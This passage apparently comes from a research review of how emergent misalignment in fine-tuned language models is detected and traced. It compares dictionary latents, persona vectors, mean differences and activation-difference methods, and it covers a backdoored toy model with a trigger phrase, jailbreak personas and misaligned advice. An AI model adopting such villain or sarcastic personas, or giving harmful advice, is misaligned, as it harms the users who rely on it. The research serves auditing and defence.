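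Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations of which about 2 to 3% are toxic. Training a base Qwen2 model on all the English conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When they kept only the 5% of examples that the less compute-intensive projection method rated safest, the model still had a benchmark score of 67, and its evil score was 0.8. Part of the reduction in evil score may come from training on less data, since the score rose with the amount of data. The differences in evil score are also small on a 100-point scale.

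Broad training data may be harder to assess. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes attempts to predict how such data changes a model's values as "somewhat inconclusive". Text embeddings, which represent only what a text is about and how it is written, worked surprisingly well as predictors. Some of the apparent changes in values were related to how often the model refused to answer.

### Distance to toxic latents

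According to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) find that training data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment if the sparse autoencoder latents it activates lie close to toxic latents, so developers can filter data by this distance.

The idea relies on superposition, where a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. If a harmless latent's decoder vector has a cosine of 0.3 with a toxic latent's, training that strengthens the harmless latent by 5 units also moves the activations 1.5 units in the toxic direction.

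By this account, toxicity could rise as a side effect, even if it doesn't help the model predict the training answers. The steering test in GPT-4o suggests that it does help, at least with bad advice. Both explanations could be partly right, and overlap might matter more for data such as insecure code, which has no obvious connection to a villain.

### Whether reading the data would be enough

A text classifier is the obvious alternative to all these methods, since it takes little effort and needs no access to the model's activations. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier called WildGuard with influence functions. When half of the training data was good advice and half was bad, WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 92% for influence scores. A classifier is therefore probably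 enough for finding openly bad advice among good advice.

Filtering out the most harmful-looking examples works poorly when all the data is bad. Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on wrong career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. Removing the fifth of the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful barely changed this rate, but removing the fifth with the highest influence scores reduced it to about 40%. Removing the *least* influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. How harmful an answer looks is therefore an imperfect guide to how much it contributes to misalignment.

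Part of the difference comes from how well the model learns the task. Training on only the least influential 20% of examples reduced the rate of bad career advice itself from about 95% to just under 80%. The most influential examples varied between models, and scores worked best on the model that had produced them. If the same is true of scores from latents or persona vectors, developers would have to compute them separately for each model.

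### No direct comparison of the two detectors

None of these studies compares a dictionary latent and a persona vector as detectors on the same models. Kowal and colleagues came close, because their Concept Influence method works with either kind of direction. But their main experiments used persona vectors, and they used latents mostly to sort influential examples into themes, such as conspiracy theories and criminality.

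Researchers used latents to detect misalignment in a toy model with 33 million parameters, trained to write stories normally but produce hostile text after a trigger phrase. They used crosscoders to find latents whose directions had changed during this training, then searched for the training examples that influenced those latents most. This found the examples containing the trigger with an AUPRC of 0.946, even though the search used no information about the trigger or the hostile behaviour. A persona vector would have required someone to suspect the hostility first. But the change was extreme for such a small model, so the result may not carry over to subtle misalignment in a large one.

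A persona vector from the original model also may not stay accurate as fine-tuning changes the model. Zeng and colleagues leave to future research whether their map of a model's traits survives fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from early pretraining still steer the finished chat model, which is encouraging. But a vector that steers well could still give misleading measurements if the model's usual activations have shifted.

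A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has both a public sparse autoencoder and published results with persona vectors. Researchers could fine-tune it on mixtures containing 0%, 5% and 25% bad data in several subjects, then measure how early activation along each direction rises and how often it rises after harmless training. They should include a text classifier and a test of the narrow task as baselines, because a detector that needs access to activations is worth using only if it does better than both.

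### Tracing latents to web documents

Latents can also help researchers look for the kinds of pretraining text that misaligned personas come from. Vetter and colleagues searched one million web documents for text that activates 23 of the latents they had used to induce misalignment by steering. The documents covered 24 topics equally and came from an open pretraining corpus, which stands in for the unpublished training data of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. For each latent, they averaged its activation over all tokens in each document and examined the 1,000 documents with the highest averages.

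Many of these documents were about fictional villains, domination or coercion, and often came from blogs or fan pages. The harmful jailbreak persona in Gemma 3 27B had the clearest villain profile. But some documents were first-person accounts of abuse, so a text can activate one of these latents without being malicious. The sarcasm latents were active on mocking texts about many different subjects.

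Vetter and colleagues checked whether the search had found relevant texts by fine-tuning each model on the top 1,000 documents for one latent at a time. The latent became more active in 21 of 23 cases. They then tested whether such texts could make a model misaligned. For three latents, they started from the top 50,000 documents, filtered them for quality and harmfulness, and had a language model write a user prompt for each document, so that the document could serve as the response. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs.

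They made two training sets from these pairs. In one, GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the web formatting but kept the original content and tone. In the other, it used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The table shows results for the two Gemma models, trained at the same learning rate, as shares of all answers to the eight standard questions.

| Model | Human-written documents | Synthetic pairs based on them | Synthetic pairs based on random documents |
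|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.6% misaligned, 32% incoherent | 10.4% misaligned, 9.6% incoherent | 4.0% misaligned |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.3% misaligned, 73% incoherent | 6.3% misaligned, 16% incoherent | 3.8% misaligned |

The human-written texts mostly made the models incoherent. At lower learning rates, some models stayed coherent, but almost none of their answers were misaligned. The synthetic pairs caused clear misalignment, though much less than the 25 to 35% that subtly harmful advice caused in Gemma 3. They also caused it when swapped between the two models, so the effect doesn't depend on using a model's own latent to find the documents.

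The random documents show that both content and synthetic style matter. Synthetic pairs based on them caused some misalignment, but the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high overall with pairs based on the villain and domination documents.

It is less clear why the original texts didn't cause misalignment. They also came with user prompts, so putting a question before a harmful text isn't enough. The text may have to read like an assistant's answer, or it may have to be phrased as a language model would phrase it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role, which training on a story about a villain wouldn't do. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make minimal changes to the answers in their own human-written datasets, incoherence and misalignment fell, so unfamiliar phrasing probably explains at least the incoherence.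 Researchers could test the two explanations for the lack of misalignment by training a model on harmful answers that people wrote in reply to questions.

The search also can't show that villain stories created these latents. A latent that formed from other texts could still be most active on villains. To test this, researchers would have to pretrain a model with villain stories added or removed, which was beyond Vetter and colleagues' computing budget.

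## What the dictionary contributed that cheaper methods did not

Researchers have to find a latent before they can search the web for texts that activate it, and in GPT-4o that took a dictionary of 2.1 million latents. Methods that need less compute reached some of the same results at about the same time. The dictionary's contribution depends partly on which results it produced first, and partly on whether another method could have produced them at all.

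### The order of events

Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in February 2025. They found it by sampling answers, so the behaviour, the test questions and a grading method were public before anyone published a cause inside the model. Arditi and Chen ran their dictionary search in May but set it aside.

In June, two teams published directions that control the behaviour. Soligo and colleagues derived theirs from behaviour, as a mean difference, without a dictionary. Adding it to a well-behaved model made the model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models better behaved. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published the toxic persona latent the same month, and they list Soligo and colleagues' work among several concurrent studies that support their own findings. If anything, the mean difference came first, since preprint numbers run in order of submission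 and those in Kassem and colleagues' reference list place Soligo and colleagues' paper before OpenAI's. Persona vectors followed in July.

Researchers didn't need a dictionary to show that one direction can control broad misalignment. They can also show it with a direction derived from behaviour, which takes very little data. Haseeb and Tahir later made one from only 50 pairs of answers. The case for the dictionary therefore has to be that it produced candidates nobody had named, separated personas that an average would have merged, or gave the directions a readable meaning.

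### Candidates that nobody had named

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that dictionaries are good for discovering unknown concepts, such as what biases a model's answers. They may be the weaker tool when the concept is known beforehand, as in finding texts that mention dogs, but on this view that is little evidence against using them for discovery. AxBench, in which mean differences beat latents, tested only concepts that the researchers had already named.

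Emergent misalignment falls somewhere in between, because OpenAI's researchers knew the behaviour and were looking for its cause. They didn't have to guess that a toxic character was involved, a guess the persona vector method would have required. But they used a misalignment score to pick ten latents out of 1,000. A direction derived from behaviour uses much the same information, since it needs only a grader that can tell bad answers from good ones.

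The ranking that produced the 1,000 candidates is also a mean difference, computed separately for each latent. These differences make up most of the fine-tuning shift, so subtracting the mean activations directly would have shown the researchers the same overall change. The dictionary let them read that change as a list of topics and characters and test each one separately.

The right latents are harder to find without prompts that bring out the misbehaviour. When Wang and colleagues ranked the latents on training examples alone, the toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100, but an auditor would have had to pick them out from 96 others. The other six latents all ranked 316th or lower.

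That result may slightly overstate how well the method works. The ranks are averages over nine misaligned models, and an auditor usually has only one. All eight advice datasets in this test contained obviously wrong answers, which tend to activate sarcasm latents, so those latents might have ranked lower after training on subtle mistakes. A label like "sarcasm in fiction" also isn't an obvious warning sign.

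An auditing exercise that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 gives better evidence of discovery, and Wang and colleagues cite it. Some teams used sparse autoencoders to identify a problem they didn't know about in advance and to trace it to the training data. This shows that a dictionary can help find an unknown problem, but it doesn't show that the teams needed one to do so.

### Several personas instead of one average

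Subtracting one average activation from another gives a single vector, however many kinds of bad answer went into it. OpenAI's search found ten latents with different effects. The sarcasm latents are the most surprising, because a developer listing the traits behind malicious advice probably wouldn't start with sarcasm.

Mean differences can also give several vectors if researchers first sort the answers into categories. Soligo and colleagues did this and found separate vectors for specific kinds of misalignment. But researchers have to think of the categories beforehand.

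In this case, the categories could have come from reading the answers. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues noticed that many answers flagged as misaligned fit better in another category, such as satirical or absurd. They also observed that misaligned models sometimes troll the user instead of being malicious. Averaging the activations over the satirical answers that their grader discards would have given a sarcasm direction without a dictionary. It is less certain that anyone would have tried steering with it, because discarding the answers treats sarcasm as noise, and only the latents suggested that it was a cause.

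A long enough list of traits would also have included sarcasm. Lu and colleagues made vectors for 240 traits, and in Llama 3.3 70B, "sarcastic" was one of the five least similar to the model's ordinary assistant manner. If each trait needs 1,200 answers, as in their procedure for roles, the whole list takes 288,000 answers. At 200 tokens per answer, that is about 58 million tokens, while OpenAI trained its dictionary on 136 billion. Steering with all 240 vectors and scoring the results would take less work than OpenAI's test of 1,000 latents. Somebody still has to write the list, but they don't have to know which trait matters.

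### What the activating texts add

Researchers name a persona vector after the trait they asked for, but they name a latent by reading the texts that activate it. Because they didn't choose those texts, they can use them to correct a wrong guess about what the model is doing.

Some ways of interpreting a direction work just as well without a dictionary. The logit lens, for example, finds the words closest to any vector. For the toxic persona latent, those words concern killing and would have been enough to identify it. For the sarcastic advice latent, they include "align", "preferably", "mission" and "cycles", which don't suggest sarcasm. The sarcasm became clear from the texts that activate the latent, which include a parody of yoga instructions that encourages self-loathing and injury, and a mock guide for executives who want a hostile workplace.

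Researchers could also look for the texts whose activations project most strongly onto a persona vector, so even this kind of reading doesn't strictly require a dictionary. The results would probably be harder to interpret, because a persona vector is a mean difference that combines many properties, and a text can score highly because of any one of them, whereas a latent is inactive on almost all texts.

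### What the researchers already knew

OpenAI's researchers were more optimistic about dictionaries. They write that they were "more quickly able to make progress using SAEs" than with simpler ways of finding directions, and that the method kept finding relevant latents when they changed the experiment. They don't specify in their discussion which simpler methods they tried or how much time they saved, so the comparison is an impression, although they were best placed to form one.

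They also concede that this was a relatively easy case. Other researchers had already found the behaviour and written prompts that brought it out, and a grader could detect it without extensive sampling. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so a change towards malice was likely to be among the largest changes in the model. An auditor looking for unknown problems in a finished product would have few of these advantages.

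Even the idea of a persona appeared in plain text. After training, o3-mini's reasoning included references to a "bad boy persona", while the original model's reasoning had often included references to answering as ChatGPT. A reader could have guessed that a bad character had appeared and perhaps that the usual one had receded, which is roughly what OpenAI later found in GPT-4o's activations.

But such characters appeared only sometimes in the models' reasoning, and GPT-4o doesn't produce written reasoning before it answers. The reasoning could have suggested the hypothesis, but to test it, researchers would still have needed some kind of direction to add to the activations or subtract from them.

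### Activation differences on unrelated text

In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues introduced the Activation Difference Lens in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The method doesn't need a dictionary, a named trait, the fine-tuning data or any prompts that bring out the misbehaviour.

The researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens. They average the activations at each position and subtract one model's averages from the other's, which gives a fine-tuning shift for each of the five positions. The text is unrelated to the fine-tuning, so the shift must reflect changes that are present in the fine-tuned model regardless of the input.

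The researchers then interpret the shift in two ways. In the first, called Patchscope, they use a prompt in which each word is repeated and insert the shift into the activation at the end of the prompt. The model continues the pattern with words that match the shift. In the second, they steer the fine-tuned model with the shift and look at what it writes.

Patchscope's top words for a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the same model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it pitched high-growth stocks instead.

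Minder and colleagues measured how informative this is on 33 fine-tuned models, six of them emergently misaligned and most of the rest trained on false facts. They gave the results for each model to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out what that model had learned. A second model graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
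| Lens results, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

For a misaligned model, a grade of 2 means the agent identified either the subject of the training data or the bad advice. Higher grades require both, and the highest also require recognising that the model is generally misaligned. Using only the lens results, the agent reliably noticed bad training data or strange behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

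The method is therefore very good at revealing what a model was trained on, but a developer usually knows that already. Researchers studying emergent misalignment were puzzled about why such training makes a model malicious on unrelated topics, and the words "stocks" and "options" don't explain it. The agent did get further with the finance model, earning a 5 for concluding that the model recommended extreme risks even outside finance. But it only described the behaviour and didn't identify a villain or sarcastic character that would account for it.

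Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so the model can predict them better by representing that subject constantly. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the shift with the original model's. The model then predicted its training data less well, and in two of three cases it predicted ordinary text better. As a control, they made the same replacement along the difference between two of the model's own activations, which had almost no effect in most cases. This control is stricter than the random vectors in many steering experiments, because the model is more likely to use a direction that comes from its own activations.

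Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces. In models trained on false facts, adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents reduced them substantially, and with equal amounts the agents' average score was no longer above 2. Broad chat training left few traces or none. Narrow training therefore produces an unrealistically strong signal, which is a problem for the whole field because dictionary searches on narrowly trained models rely on it too. Some evidence suggests that latents can pick up weaker signals. Latent #10 became more active in GPT-4o when only 5% of the training data was bad, but the other 95% was good advice or code of the same kind rather than unrelated text, and the researchers already knew which latent to watch.

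### A dictionary trained to find the difference

Kassem and colleagues tried to improve the dictionary side of the comparison. An ordinary crosscoder can ignore a small change from fine-tuning, because the change contributes so little to its errors. Their Delta-Crosscoder gets an extra penalty,

‖Δ − (*W*₁ − *W*₀)*z*‖²,

where Δ is the difference between the two models' activations, *W*₁ and *W*₀ contain the decoder vectors for the fine-tuned and original models, and *z* holds the strengths of the latents that the two models don't share. To keep the penalty low, the crosscoder has to use these latents to predict what fine-tuning changed. Shared latents, which make up 20% of the dictionary, can't contribute to the prediction.

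After training, the researchers calculate what share of the total length each of a latent's two decoder vectors makes up. If the vectors are equally long, each has a share of 0.5. If one is three times as long as the other, its share is 0.75. The researchers test only the three non-shared latents at the upper end of this scale, far fewer than the 1,000 that OpenAI steered with.

Kassem and colleagues found a latent that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten of their fine-tuned models. An older crosscoder design succeeded in six. They report four successes for each of two simpler versions, although they list five for one of them. When they trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama, the non-shared latents all scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra penalty doesn't seem to create differences that aren't there.

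In the emergently misaligned models, the search found separate latents for misalignment and refusal. Adding the refusal latent made models decline harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. A single mean difference between the misaligned and original models would have combined the changes in misalignment and refusal. The dictionary separated them, although refusal directions were already well known from mean-difference research.

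Kassem and colleagues also compared their method with the Activation Difference Lens. They gave GPT-5.2 two steered answers and the five texts that most strongly activated a latent, then asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two methods scored about equally well on emergent misalignment and on false facts. Both got perfect scores on a word-guessing game, and the lens did better on a model that had picked up a preference for cats from number sequences.

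The comparison is loose because the lens's scores are the best that Minder and colleagues reported, and they came from a different grader and an agent that could question the models. Kassem and colleagues think this favors the lens, and their method did reach similar scores without any questions. But they trained their crosscoder on about 200 million tokens, 4,000 times the 50,000 that the lens averages over in each model, and every new pair of models needs a new crosscoder. The dictionary had no clear advantage over subtraction for working out what somebody trained a model to do.

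### Comparing only the answers

An even simpler method does not use activations. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped these into general hypotheses. They compared this with a dictionary method in which a third model reads the answers, and the latents that activate more often on one model's answers become the hypotheses.

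Both methods found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice promoted harmful actions. The language model directly described the advice as "unethical, dangerous, or harmful", while the dictionary method described it as presented in a simplified or overconfident way. The hypothesis about harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of 500 new prompts (about 17), but it identified the right model every time it applied. Only the language model reported that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

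Other results favour dictionaries for this task. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a dictionary found larger differences than two language-model methods, at lower cost. Kempf and colleagues improved the language-model method and changed the dictionary method, which may explain why their results differ.

Neither method can find what doesn't show in the answers. Both missed a Gemma model's hidden assumption that its user was female, because the model never expressed it on these prompts. They also can't identify a cause, since the dictionary in this experiment was run on text, not on the activations of the models under study. But they show that, at least in this model, an auditor with no prior suspicion of emergent misalignment could have found it using ordinary prompts and no dictionary.

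### The assistant persona latent and the assistant axis

OpenAI found the assistant persona latent by looking for latents that fine-tuning on bad advice weakens, and published a full account in December 2025. A month later, Lu and colleagues described an "assistant axis" they had found by asking models to play roles. This is the closest that a method using less compute has come to repeating a dictionary discovery.

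To make the axis, Lu and colleagues took the model's average activations when it answered as itself and subtracted the average of the vectors for all the roles it fully played. The axis closely matches the direction along which the role vectors vary most, with a similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models. The ordinary assistant is almost at one end of the range along that direction, but well inside the range along each of the next nine.

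Like the latent, the axis affects behaviour. Jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona succeeded 65 to 89% of the time, and steering towards the assistant end made them much less successful. Lu and colleagues also developed a gentler intervention called activation capping, which changes an activation *h* to

*h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0),

where *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and *τ* is a minimum value. If the minimum is 5 and the activation extends only 2 units along the axis, capping adds 3. If it extends 7, nothing changes. With caps at 8 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B, harmful answers to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of ability.

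The role experiments also support OpenAI's distinction between latents that drive misalignment and latents that protect against it. Models that had moved away from the assistant end in one turn were more likely to answer a harmful request in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the assistant, and only the demon gave harmful answers at a high rate. So leaving the assistant persona makes malice possible, but something else determines whether it appears. Steering away from the assistant only slightly increased the success of jailbreaks, much as subtracting OpenAI's protective latents often did little to misalign GPT-4o.

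The latent and the axis may still be different directions. They come from different models, and a search found no published cosine between an assistant latent and an assistant axis in the same model. Lu and colleagues tested jailbreaks and long conversations, not models with emergent misalignment. The latent also looks more specific, because it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. One result suggests that a simple contrast would have led to the latent. When OpenAI had GPT-4o answer the same questions as an assistant and as a user, the latent ranked ninth among those more active in the assistant's answers.

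### Found first or found only this way

For most of the dictionary's findings, there was a cheaper route at the time or soon afterwards.

| Finding | With a dictionary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| One direction can control broad misalignment | June 2025 | Mean difference, June 2025 |
| A misaligned character is involved | June 2025 | o3-mini's written reasoning, June 2025 |
| Sarcasm directions can cause misalignment | June 2025 | Possible with a sarcasm vector |
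| Restoring the assistant persona makes a model safer | December 2025 | Assistant axis, January 2026 |

The sarcasm result is the strongest candidate for something researchers would have missed without the dictionary. A sarcasm vector takes little computation, but someone first needs a reason to make one, or a list of traits long enough to include sarcasm. OpenAI's researchers thought to examine sarcasm because of the dictionary, even though satirical answers were already appearing in their evaluation.

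The fiction latents are an even clearer example of something nobody would have thought to ask for. No developer investigating bad car advice would write a system prompt for "miscellaneous fiction", yet that latent was among the ten strongest. It is also one of the hardest to learn from. A search that doesn't start from named traits can find causes that don't correspond to any trait, and researchers then have a direction that works but don't know why.

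We can't tell from the dates what would have happened without the dictionary, partly because later researchers knew OpenAI's results. Lu and colleagues, for example, looked for an assistant direction after others had shown that personas matter. A blind test would be more informative, in which several teams audit the same fine-tuned models without knowing what is wrong with them, some with a dictionary, some with mean differences and Patchscope, and some with only the models' answers. The models should include behaviours that rarely appear in ordinary conversation, and their training data should be mixed with enough unrelated text that the teams can't guess the problem from its subject matter.
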